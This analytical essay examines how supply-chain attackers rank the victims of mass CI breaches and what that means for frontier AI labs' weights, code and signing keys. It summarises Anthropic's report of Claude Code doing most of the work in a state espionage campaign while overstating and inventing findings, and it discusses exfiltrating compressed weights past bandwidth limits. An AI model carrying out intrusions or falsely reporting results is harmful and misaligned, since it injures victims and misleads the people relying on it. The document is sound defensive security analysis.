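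The theft can also make it easy to see which victims are valuable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but that learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth. After a breach of a build service, attackers may get the equivalent information with almost no extra work. The Codecov attackers received a repository address with each set of secrets, and the 2022 attacker could use each stolen token to look up its owner's organisations.

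The 2022 campaign fits Herley's account best, because the attacker looked for signs of value before spending much effort on anyone. GhostAction and wfx-loot fit too, because their attackers behaved almost entirely like Herley's Carl. Each extra repository took them almost no effort, so they had no reason to skip a project that had been inactive for ten years. After LiteLLM's October release, the attacker tested which AI models each stolen account could use, to find value that couldn't be inferred from a company's name.

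The tj-actions case is harder to explain with Herley's formula. The attackers already controlled a tool with thousands of users, so attacking all of them would have taken little more effort than attacking Coinbase. The formula implies that they should have done so immediately. They probably waited because they feared discovery, but the formula leaves out the risk that one victim's alarm will end access to the others. It also leaves out how quickly stolen secrets expire.

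Herley's argument is also about money, and his later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* applies it to criminals who must expect to make a profit. A government's spies can spend more on a victim than the victim's data would sell for. But they have a limited number of skilled people, so they should still select victims, using different signs of value.

It would be hard to prove Herley wrong from these cases, because almost nobody has published what an attack cost or earned. The main figures are TeamPCP's asking prices for Mistral's and GitHub's code, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid them.

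### What ranking is worth: an invented example

Suppose a breach exposes 200 victims. Four are worth 100 units each to the attackers and the other 196 are worth 1 each, for a total of 596. The attackers can handle 10 victims a day. Each day, half of the secrets that still work stop working, and the attackers discover that a secret no longer works only after spending a tenth of a day on it.

The average victim is worth 2.98 units, so attackers who work in random order make about 30 units on the first day. On the second day, half the secrets they try no longer work, and they make about 15. They make about 7 on the third day, and their total approaches 60. If they start with the most valuable victims, they make 406 units on the first day, from all four big victims and six small ones. The later days add about 10, for a total of 416, about seven times as much for the same work.

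If they can instead handle all 200 on the first day, they make 596 in any order, and ranking gains them nothing.

| What the attackers can do | Random order | Best first |
|---|---|---|
| Handle 10 a day | 60 | 416 |
| Handle 10 a day, with a script removing dead secrets each morning | 128 | 439 |
| Handle all 200 on the first day | 596 | 596 |

Thieves may test keys so widely because testing more than doubles the takings of attackers who have no idea which victims matter (middle row). It adds little for attackers who do know. The decoy key in Daniel Hückmann's CircleCI account would have caught either kind.

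Ranking also takes time. If secrets stop working while the attackers rank their list, one day of ranking cuts the 416 to 208, two days to 104, and three days to 52, which is worse than not ranking at all. But before anyone knows of the breach, few secrets stop working, so the attackers lose almost nothing by ranking. The CircleCI thieves had thirteen days before the company warned its customers. This is one reason for a breached service to announce early, even if it can't yet say who is affected.

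All of this depends on value being concentrated. If the 200 victims were worth 2.98 units each, the order would make no difference.

### What automation changes

When the attackers handle 10 victims a day and start with the best, they successfully exploit only about 16 of the 196 small victims, or 8 per cent. In the last row of the example, where they can handle everyone on the first day, they exploit all 196. Larkfield, the invented maker of dental booking software, is safe at 10 a day mainly because the attackers are busy with more attractive victims. It loses that protection if automation gives them enough time for everyone.

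Automation might also speed up only the ranking of victims. An AI model could read stolen code and server names, guess who owns them and put the most valuable victims at the top, while people still did the break-ins. Selective exploitation would then become faster and more accurate, and small victims would be about as safe as before. The archive from the Trivy campaign would suit such a tool, because many of its files don't name a company. There is no public evidence that TeamPCP used one.

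Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the best-known account of AI sorting stolen data, concerns a different kind of attack. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. In September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

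Human operators chose the 30 organisations, and Claude then sorted data inside the ones they breached. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and categorise it by intelligence value. Anthropic's account does not describe Claude ranking victims against each other, and the campaign did not start from a mass breach.

The account is more useful for estimating staff time. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. In another, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes approving a break-in. If those two reviews were all the human work a victim needed, one person could oversee 16 to 68 victims in an eight-hour day, compared with the 10 that a whole group handles in the invented example. The real number would be lower because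 the operators also had to set up each attack and check Claude's claims.

Checking was necessary because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it would be a smaller obstacle to ranking victims. Suppose a tool in the invented example marks 20 victims as valuable, but only four of them are. Attackers who work through those 20 first, in random order, still make about 317 units, compared with 60 with no ranking and 416 with a perfect one.

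*Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a post on a vendor's blog, criticises Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise (the internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints that defenders use to look for the same intruder). The post is a weak source, but it is right that Anthropic's report contains none. The attack is hard to check from outside because Anthropic published neither these indicators nor the victims' names.

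Publishing indicators would do little to confirm the claims about sorting, though, because those rest on Anthropic's own records of what the operators asked Claude to do. Redacted extracts from those records would be better evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how readers take the story, since it sells the model and ends the report by urging defenders to use AI. But Anthropic also admits that its product helped spies and made things up. This is the third grade of evidence, like Microsoft's remarks about CircleCI, though Anthropic gives much more detail.

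### How the SolarWinds operators told victims apart

The best public record of how attackers sorted the victims of a mass breach is from 2020, and it shows that they used very little information. The attackers broke into SolarWinds' automated build system and added a backdoor, called SUNBURST, to updates of its Orion software released between March and June. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* reports that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100.

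Some of the 18,000 customers that news reports often counted as victims never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* cites a White House count of about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies, close to the company's estimate.

The backdoor waited at least two weeks and then made contact through DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. It asked for the address of a long, random-looking name under a domain the attackers controlled. The name contained, in coded form, the name of the victim's internal network and later a list of its security products. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, by a network-security company that decoded these requests, explains that the address in the reply was an instruction:

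- **Continue**: the default, which meant that the attackers had not yet decided.
- **Stop**: the backdoor made no further contact.
- **Target**: the backdoor would accept the address of a second server, from which the operators could control it.

One machine that the attackers rejected reported its network name on 4 July 2020 and, an hour later, that it was running the security product Carbon Black. The attackers sent it the instruction to stop on 7 July. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* estimates that about 99.5 per cent of the installed backdoors never reached the second stage.

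The 23 network names that reached the second stage included some belonging to Cisco, the security company Qualys and Pima County in Arizona. Another was "WincoreWindows.local", which belongs to a West Virginia company that makes windows and doors. The backdoor there finished reporting on 22 May and was in the second stage by 26 May. Netresec thinks the attackers mistook the company for Microsoft. A month later they targeted a network called "wctc.msft", whose name sounds like Microsoft's. The list also includes "nsanet.local", which does not belong to the National Security Agency.

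The Wincore mistake is good evidence that the attackers chose victims largely by name. It also makes it less likely that they used a stolen customer list. Before the attack, they had copied a file that SolarWinds thinks may have come from its customer portal, which held customers' names and details of their registered Orion servers. With that list they could have found out that Wincore makes windows, so either the file did not contain the list or they did not check it.

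The reasons for each decision are still uncertain. Sandin and Wise, of the security company Infoblox, could not determine from DNS traffic why the attackers gave one reply rather than another. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* cites a diagram by FireEye, the security company that discovered the backdoor, in which the test is whether the network's name is "interesting to attack". The diagram doesn't explain what made a name interesting. The DNS records are still unusually strong evidence of the second grade, because outsiders can decode them, which they can't do with GitHub's logs from 2022.

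Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) shows how much work each chosen victim then required. The attackers apparently spent about a month selecting victims and preparing. They built a different implant for each machine, with its own file name, folder and control server, so a company that found one could not easily help others find theirs. They also kept the implants separate from the Orion software, apparently because they thought the backdoor too valuable to lose if someone discovered an implant. In June they removed the malicious code from SolarWinds' build system. Microsoft suggests they may have found enough interesting targets by then.

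These attackers did not have to act before stolen secrets expired. The backdoor went undiscovered until December 2020, and they were still moving victims to the second stage in late September. They still selected their victims, so limited staff and fear of discovery must be enough to make attackers do so. Automation could ease the staff shortage, but it would not make entering thousands of networks any safer. Spies who want to stay hidden for months would probably still choose a few victims even if an AI could handle all of them, but criminals who need only a few days might not.

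### Famous victims are easier to see

Any list of known victims is biased towards famous companies, which can afford investigators and may have a duty to tell shareholders. Suppose attackers break into 20 of a tool's customers at random, and two of them are famous. If each famous victim has an 80 per cent chance of being publicly identified and each obscure one has a 5 per cent chance, the public will hear of 1.6 famous victims and 0.9 obscure ones on average. Famous companies would then make up nearly two thirds of the known victims but only a tenth of the real ones, and the attackers would seem to have targeted them.

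The Codecov evidence is open to this problem because nearly all the victims that came forward were software or technology companies. The Mercor case has the same problem, since the breach was newsworthy because of Mercor's customers.

Netresec's list is a useful check because it is based on DNS records, not on which victims came forward. It includes many well-known names, so the SolarWinds attackers' interest in them was real, but it also includes local governments and a window maker. Netresec marked only nine of the 23 organisations as confirmed. It contacted the organisations before publishing and understood that many already knew they had been targeted, though they might not have said so publicly. The list is incomplete because it covers only the DNS requests that volunteers had collected.

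Researchers' methods add to the bias, because researchers traced the code aimed at Coinbase through copies of Coinbase's own repositories. Anyone who found similar code aimed at a little-known company might not have been interested in it.

The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because the most selective attackers are the least likely to get caught. People noticed several of these breaches because the attackers were clumsy or indiscriminate. A malicious LiteLLM package disrupted a researcher's machine, the TanStack malware broke some tests, and the tj-actions attackers redirected every tag of a popular tool. If the tj-actions attackers had stopped after failing at Coinbase, the case might have ended with a deleted workflow and a private warning. Anyone judging from known cases will therefore probably overestimate how often attackers go after famous companies and underestimate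 how often they choose their victims carefully.

Correcting either bias would take counts from companies that can see all the victims, including the ones the attackers ignored, rather than more statements from victims. GitHub, for example, could publish how many organisations the 2022 attacker listed and then left alone.

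## What the pattern implies for frontier labs

Without such counts, nobody can measure how often attackers single out a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The case that they would do so rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Labs build their software with the same shared tools as everyone else.
2. Mass breaches of those tools will therefore sometimes expose a lab's secrets.
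3. Attackers who choose among the exposed organisations will rank a lab highly.
4. A lab should therefore expect more follow-up effort than an average victim.

The cases support the first two steps directly, since malicious versions of Axios and the TanStack libraries both reached OpenAI within six weeks. The third step is partly inference. The 2022 attacker and the SolarWinds operators chose among their victims, apparently starting from organisations' names. A lab's name is easy to recognise, but no published log shows an attacker ranking a lab above other victims, and OpenAI reported no further intrusion after the TanStack worm got into its repositories.

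If the third step holds even weakly, the fourth follows. Suppose a breach exposes 2,500 organisations and the attackers follow up on 50, so the average victim has a 2 per cent chance of being pursued. If half of all attackers choose by value and the rest pick at random, and half of those who choose by value would include a lab among their 50, the lab's chance is about 26 per cent. If only one attacker in ten chooses by value, it is still about 7 per cent. The lab's chance is above average as long as more than one in 50 of the attackers who choose by value would include it. That threshold is low, but how far a particular lab exceeds it depends mostly on who has the stolen secrets.

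### RAND's attacker classes

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorts possible attackers into five classes in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Each class, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for "operational capacity"), has a rough ceiling on people, time and money:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
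|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers; capable groups when they have no particular target |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
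| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND pairs each class with a security level. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop an OC3 operation, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop most OC5 operations.

A victim can face a higher level in this table once attackers single it out, even if the attackers are the same people. RAND puts a capable criminal group in OC2 when it attacks without a particular target, but the same group can mount an OC3 operation if several members spend months on one company. A lab whose defences stop a worm like TeamPCP's may therefore need a higher level of defence once people start attacking it manually.

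RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including tampering with code that a lab builds into its own and breaking into suppliers who hold its information. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up, keeps the five classes but covers research secrets instead of weights. The 20 experts it consulted rated attacks through shared software as highly feasible even for amateurs, and the report calls such attacks "a near-universal threat surface". Those ratings are opinions, mostly from a workshop in May 2025, but the breaches since then fit them well.

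### What the labs have promised

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a lab's defences. It describes ASL-3, the security standard the company adopted with its model Claude Opus 4, and lists attacks on build systems and software libraries among six main threats. For repositories that hold weights or security code, Anthropic requires extra review of some changes, a named team to own critical parts, and a cryptographic signature on every change. It also checks signatures in its build pipeline and scans the outside packages it uses.

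These measures would have made some of the earlier attacks harder. For example, a stolen GitHub token alone would not let a thief sign a change as an employee. The measures would do less against malware like that in the TanStack case, which arrived through the publisher's genuine pipeline.

ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and state-sponsored groups that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic excludes state programmes that "specifically target us". A state group that starts a mass breach by tampering with a popular package is using a broad technique, but if it then finds Anthropic among its victims and prepares an attack for that one company, ASL-3 no longer covers it. The SolarWinds operators switched from a broad technique to targeted attacks in this way for the few customers they selected.

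Anthropic left such attackers out of ASL-3 because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reasoning addresses misuse, but not a state that wants the weights to catch up in AI. ASL-3 is also a little narrower than RAND's SL3, since RAND's OC3 includes a senior researcher who steals the weights, while Anthropic excluded insiders who can get access to the systems that process them.

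Anthropic has since moved many of its aims into a public roadmap, including "moonshot" research on unprecedented levels of security, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company says these goals are not hard commitments, but that missing them would reflect poorly on it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched the moonshot projects and set more detailed goals for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a chapter on the roadmap.

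Other companies have promised less, or made their promises in response to a breach. OpenAI said its response to the Axios incident included further hardening the credentials in its build pipeline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers commit to securing model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

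Protection against the most capable states is still at the drafting stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from the labs, who are working on a technical plan for SL5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, wants a national programme to reach SL5 faster.

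### From a CI secret to the weights

A thief who has one of a lab's CI secrets is usually several steps away from its weights. The most direct route is a cloud key, and for that to work all of these barriers have to fail:

- **Permissions:** The key must belong to an account that can read the storage where the weights are.
- **Network limits:** The storage must accept a connection from wherever the thief is.
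- **Approval:** The thief must get around any rule that a person has to authorise access.
- **Outbound limits:** The thief must copy a very large file out before somebody notices.

A lab controls the first barrier completely, because a job that tests a website does not need to read weights. Anthropic's approval rule also looks stronger than the one that failed at LiteLLM in October, where stolen tokens were enough to approve a release. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires.

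Such a rule may not apply to the machines that run the model for customers, which presumably load the weights without needing a person's approval each time. An attacker who could change the code on those machines would not need a storage key. The barriers would then be code review, signed changes and checks on what the pipeline builds. For this reason, RAND's SL3 calls for any code that accesses the weights to be simple and to use as little outside code as possible.

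Model weights are hard to steal quickly because the files are so large. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes and expected them to grow. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and hopes eventually to set the limit so low that a thief would be unlikely to finish copying the weights before being detected. In 2025 it described the limits as preliminary and did not publish the rates.

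Compression weakens this defence. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking weights by more than 16 times with little loss of quality. Ordinary compression methods have to leave a model that still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a file that is slow to use. The effect on a two-terabyte model would be large:

| Outbound limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times |
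|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |

A thief with eleven days inside a lab, as long as the October attacker had inside LiteLLM, could take the compressed file at the middle rate but not the full file. The thief would first have to compress it inside the lab, though, which takes computing power on closely watched machines and gives the lab another chance to notice.

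Data theft may be harder to notice than labs expect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not work at the speeds of an AI data centre. A fixed limit on outbound data slows a theft even if no monitoring system detects it.

This assumes that the weights stay in the data centre. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though this would probably become rarer. A worm that infected such a laptop could bypass most of the barriers above. Nothing suggests that the two OpenAI devices infected in May held weights.

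### From a CI secret to research secrets

Attackers can reach source code in far fewer steps. A CI job has to read code to build it, so its token gives access to at least one repository, and a stolen personal token may give access to many. Attackers have already got into internal repositories at OpenAI and Meta and into Mistral's code-management system, although OpenAI says the attackers took only credentials.

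The first of the two main barriers that remain is how the lab divides its code. If the training methods are in a separate system that the stolen token can't reach, the thief gets only the code for a website or a phone app. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this separation the central principle for protecting research secrets, and their higher levels apply it to people and buildings as well as files.

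The second is whether the thief can use what they find. A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to follow it. Such a thief could still sell it, but only to a buyer who believed it was genuine and worked.

Code is small enough to copy quickly even under a bandwidth limit. At 10 megabits per second, the 5 GB of code that TeamPCP claimed to have from Mistral would take about 67 minutes to copy, compared with 18.5 days for the two-terabyte model. A thief would often download code from GitHub, where a limit on the lab's own data centre would have no effect. Some of the most valuable ideas are even shorter. Workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

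For a rival developer, a stolen method may also be worth more than a stolen model, because the developer can apply it to each new model. Copied weights provide only one model, though it can be used immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have improved every large language model they later trained.

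However, these estimates assume the secret is unique. Other researchers may find the same method within months, and a repository full of old experiments doesn't show which ones mattered. An attacker who stole a large amount of a lab's code would therefore face the same sorting problem as one with 2,500 victims, and might solve it the same way, with an AI model.

### From a CI secret to signed software

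The third route exploits the trust of people who run the lab's programs. Both of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 exposed signing certificates, so the first barrier on this route has failed twice, but no attacker is known to have passed the later ones.

A forger would still have to get past platform checks such as Apple's and persuade a victim to install the file. An attacker who controlled the lab's release pipeline, as at LiteLLM in October, could avoid both steps. The barriers would then be the people who approve releases and any checks on where the source code came from.

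The lab's own staff may be better targets than its customers, because they presumably use the company's programs at work and some of them can request access to weights. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its devices. This would block a forged program if Anthropic approves exact files, but might not if it approves anything with the company's signature. Even if the forgery ran, the attacker would have reached only a laptop and would still need a physical key and a second person's consent to get the weights.

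This route matters even if the attackers have no interest in AI. The labs' coding tools run on programmers' computers at many other companies, often with access to private code and passwords. For a group looking for its next mass breach, a lab is a supplier with very many users, much as LiteLLM was for TeamPCP.

The three routes compare as follows:

| Route | Barriers that must also fail | Furthest known progress at an AI company |
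|---|---|---|
| Weights | Permissions, network limits, approval, outbound limits | None |
| Code and research secrets | Separation of repositories, ability to use the contents | Code copied from Meta; Mistral's code offered for sale |
| Signed software | Platform checks or release approval, delivery | OpenAI's certificates exposed, no known forgery |

### What counts against the argument

Model weights are large and isolated, so there is good reason to doubt that a CI breach will lead to them soon. Size and isolation protect code much less, and signing certificates hardly at all. The argument that attackers will try still holds, because outsiders can't tell how well a lab has separated its systems until they get inside.

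A better objection is that criminals have easier ways to make money than stealing models. They can sell stolen cryptocurrency at full value within minutes, but to sell a stolen model they must find a buyer who has expensive computers and a reason to trust a thief. TeamPCP asked half as much for Mistral's code as for GitHub's. Jade Sleet, the North Korean group that Microsoft blamed for the CircleCI breach, works for a state but would probably still rank a cryptocurrency exchange above a lab.

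This objection is largely right about thieves who want cryptocurrency, but it is weaker for extortion groups, which need a victim with money and a reputation to protect. A lab could be an even better target for them than Mercor. Still, the known cases suggest that an ordinary criminal group is more likely to sell a lab's code or demand a ransom for it than to spend months trying to reach the weights.

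The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, by this route or any other, as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by November 2026. RAND does mention one case in which one of the best models of its time leaked, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, Mistral's in 2024. In both cases the copy seems to have come from outsiders the company had given the model to, so they are better evidence about the risk from partners than about the risk from build systems.

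The lack of public reports of stolen weights is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by spies. Suppose that attackers had stolen a lab's weights three times. Criminals have to advertise what they want to sell, so each of their thefts might have a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, and the chance of hearing about none of them would be one in a thousand. Spies do not need to advertise, so each of their thefts might have only a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, and the chance of hearing about none of them would be about a half.

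The 20 per cent is a guess, but it may not be too low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the lack of a known case is good evidence that criminals have not been stealing weights, but only weak evidence that states have not. It is not evidence that states have succeeded, either, since treating every missing case as a secret one would make that claim impossible to disprove.

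States also have different reasons to want a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a rival country that stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and strip out the safeguards. It would not need to find a buyer or recover its costs. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab would only have to be among a state's hundred or so most attractive targets to face one.

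There is some evidence of this demand. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six China-based AI companies of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accusation concerns companies rather than spies, but it suggests that rivals will go to considerable trouble to get the leading models' abilities. However, anyone who can get much of what they want by asking the models questions has less reason to risk a break-in.

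The argument is strong for state groups that go after a lab's code and weights, moderate for extortionists, and weak for thieves who want quick money. It would be stronger if a lab or GitHub published records showing that an attacker tested many victims' secrets and then returned only to the lab.

### Defences that follow from being a likely choice

Any company benefits from pinning its tools and limiting its tokens. A lab that expects attackers to single it out should also take precautions that would be excessive for a small firm like the fictional Larkfield.

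A frontier lab should investigate every breach of a tool it uses as if the attackers had been looking for the lab. Larkfield can reasonably stop once it has replaced its secrets, but a lab should keep looking for weeks, because attackers may start working by hand long after the automated theft, as they did at Grafana sixty hours later. The lab should also check for suspicious activity from before the breach. Coinbase's attackers copied its public repositories and practised on one of them almost two days before the attack, so a lab could watch for unfamiliar accounts that copy its projects and then start editing their build workflows.

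A lab should also replace exposed secrets before anyone confirms a theft. Replacement is worthwhile when the chance of follow-up multiplied by the damage is greater than the cost of replacing. With the invented chances from the start of this section, an average victim should replace its secrets immediately only if the damage would be at least 50 times the cost, while a lab with a 26 per cent chance of follow-up should do so if the damage would be about four times the cost. This works only if the lab already knows where all its secrets are; Grafana acted quickly and still missed one.

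Labs should sign software on a dedicated machine that does not install packages from the internet or run tests. The key can stay in a hardware device, like the one that protected Kopia's Windows key after the Codecov breach. That keeps attackers from stealing the key but not from misusing the machine, so somebody should also check which repository the code came from before the machine signs it. OpenAI's May incident is also a reason to keep certificates out of ordinary repositories, where an infected laptop can reach them.

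Build credentials should have no path to the weights, even an indirect one. The simplest way is to keep weights in a separate cloud account that does not accept any identity from the CI system. The machines that run the model can fetch new code themselves, from releases that people have approved, so the pipeline never needs a password for them. If this separation fails, limits on outbound data provide some protection. Under RAND's SL4, hardware would enforce those limits, so an intruder with administrator rights could not switch them off.

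A lab could use decoy credentials to learn whether anyone has singled it out. Both RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's standard include decoys to detect intruders, and a decoy key gave an early warning of the CircleCI theft. A lab could plant both an ordinary cloud key that any thief's script would test and a credential that only someone reading the lab's code would think worth trying, such as a login described in a document as opening an archive of old models. If only the ordinary key triggers an alert, the lab is probably one of many victims. If the other credential triggers one, someone, or an AI model working for them, has been reading the lab's code or documents.

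A lab's suppliers need similar protection, because attackers who can't get into the lab may target them instead. Under RAND's SL3, suppliers' security should match the organisation's own. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, such as code review by several people and penetration testing, but the controls it lists appear to apply to partners who run its models, not to suppliers of training data like Mercor.

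Not all small suppliers can meet a lab's security standard, and a lab that insisted on it would have few left. It could instead share less information with each supplier and require quick notice of any confirmed or suspected breach. A false alarm on the first day would usually do a lab less harm than a correct warning after thirteen days, which is how long CircleCI's customers waited.
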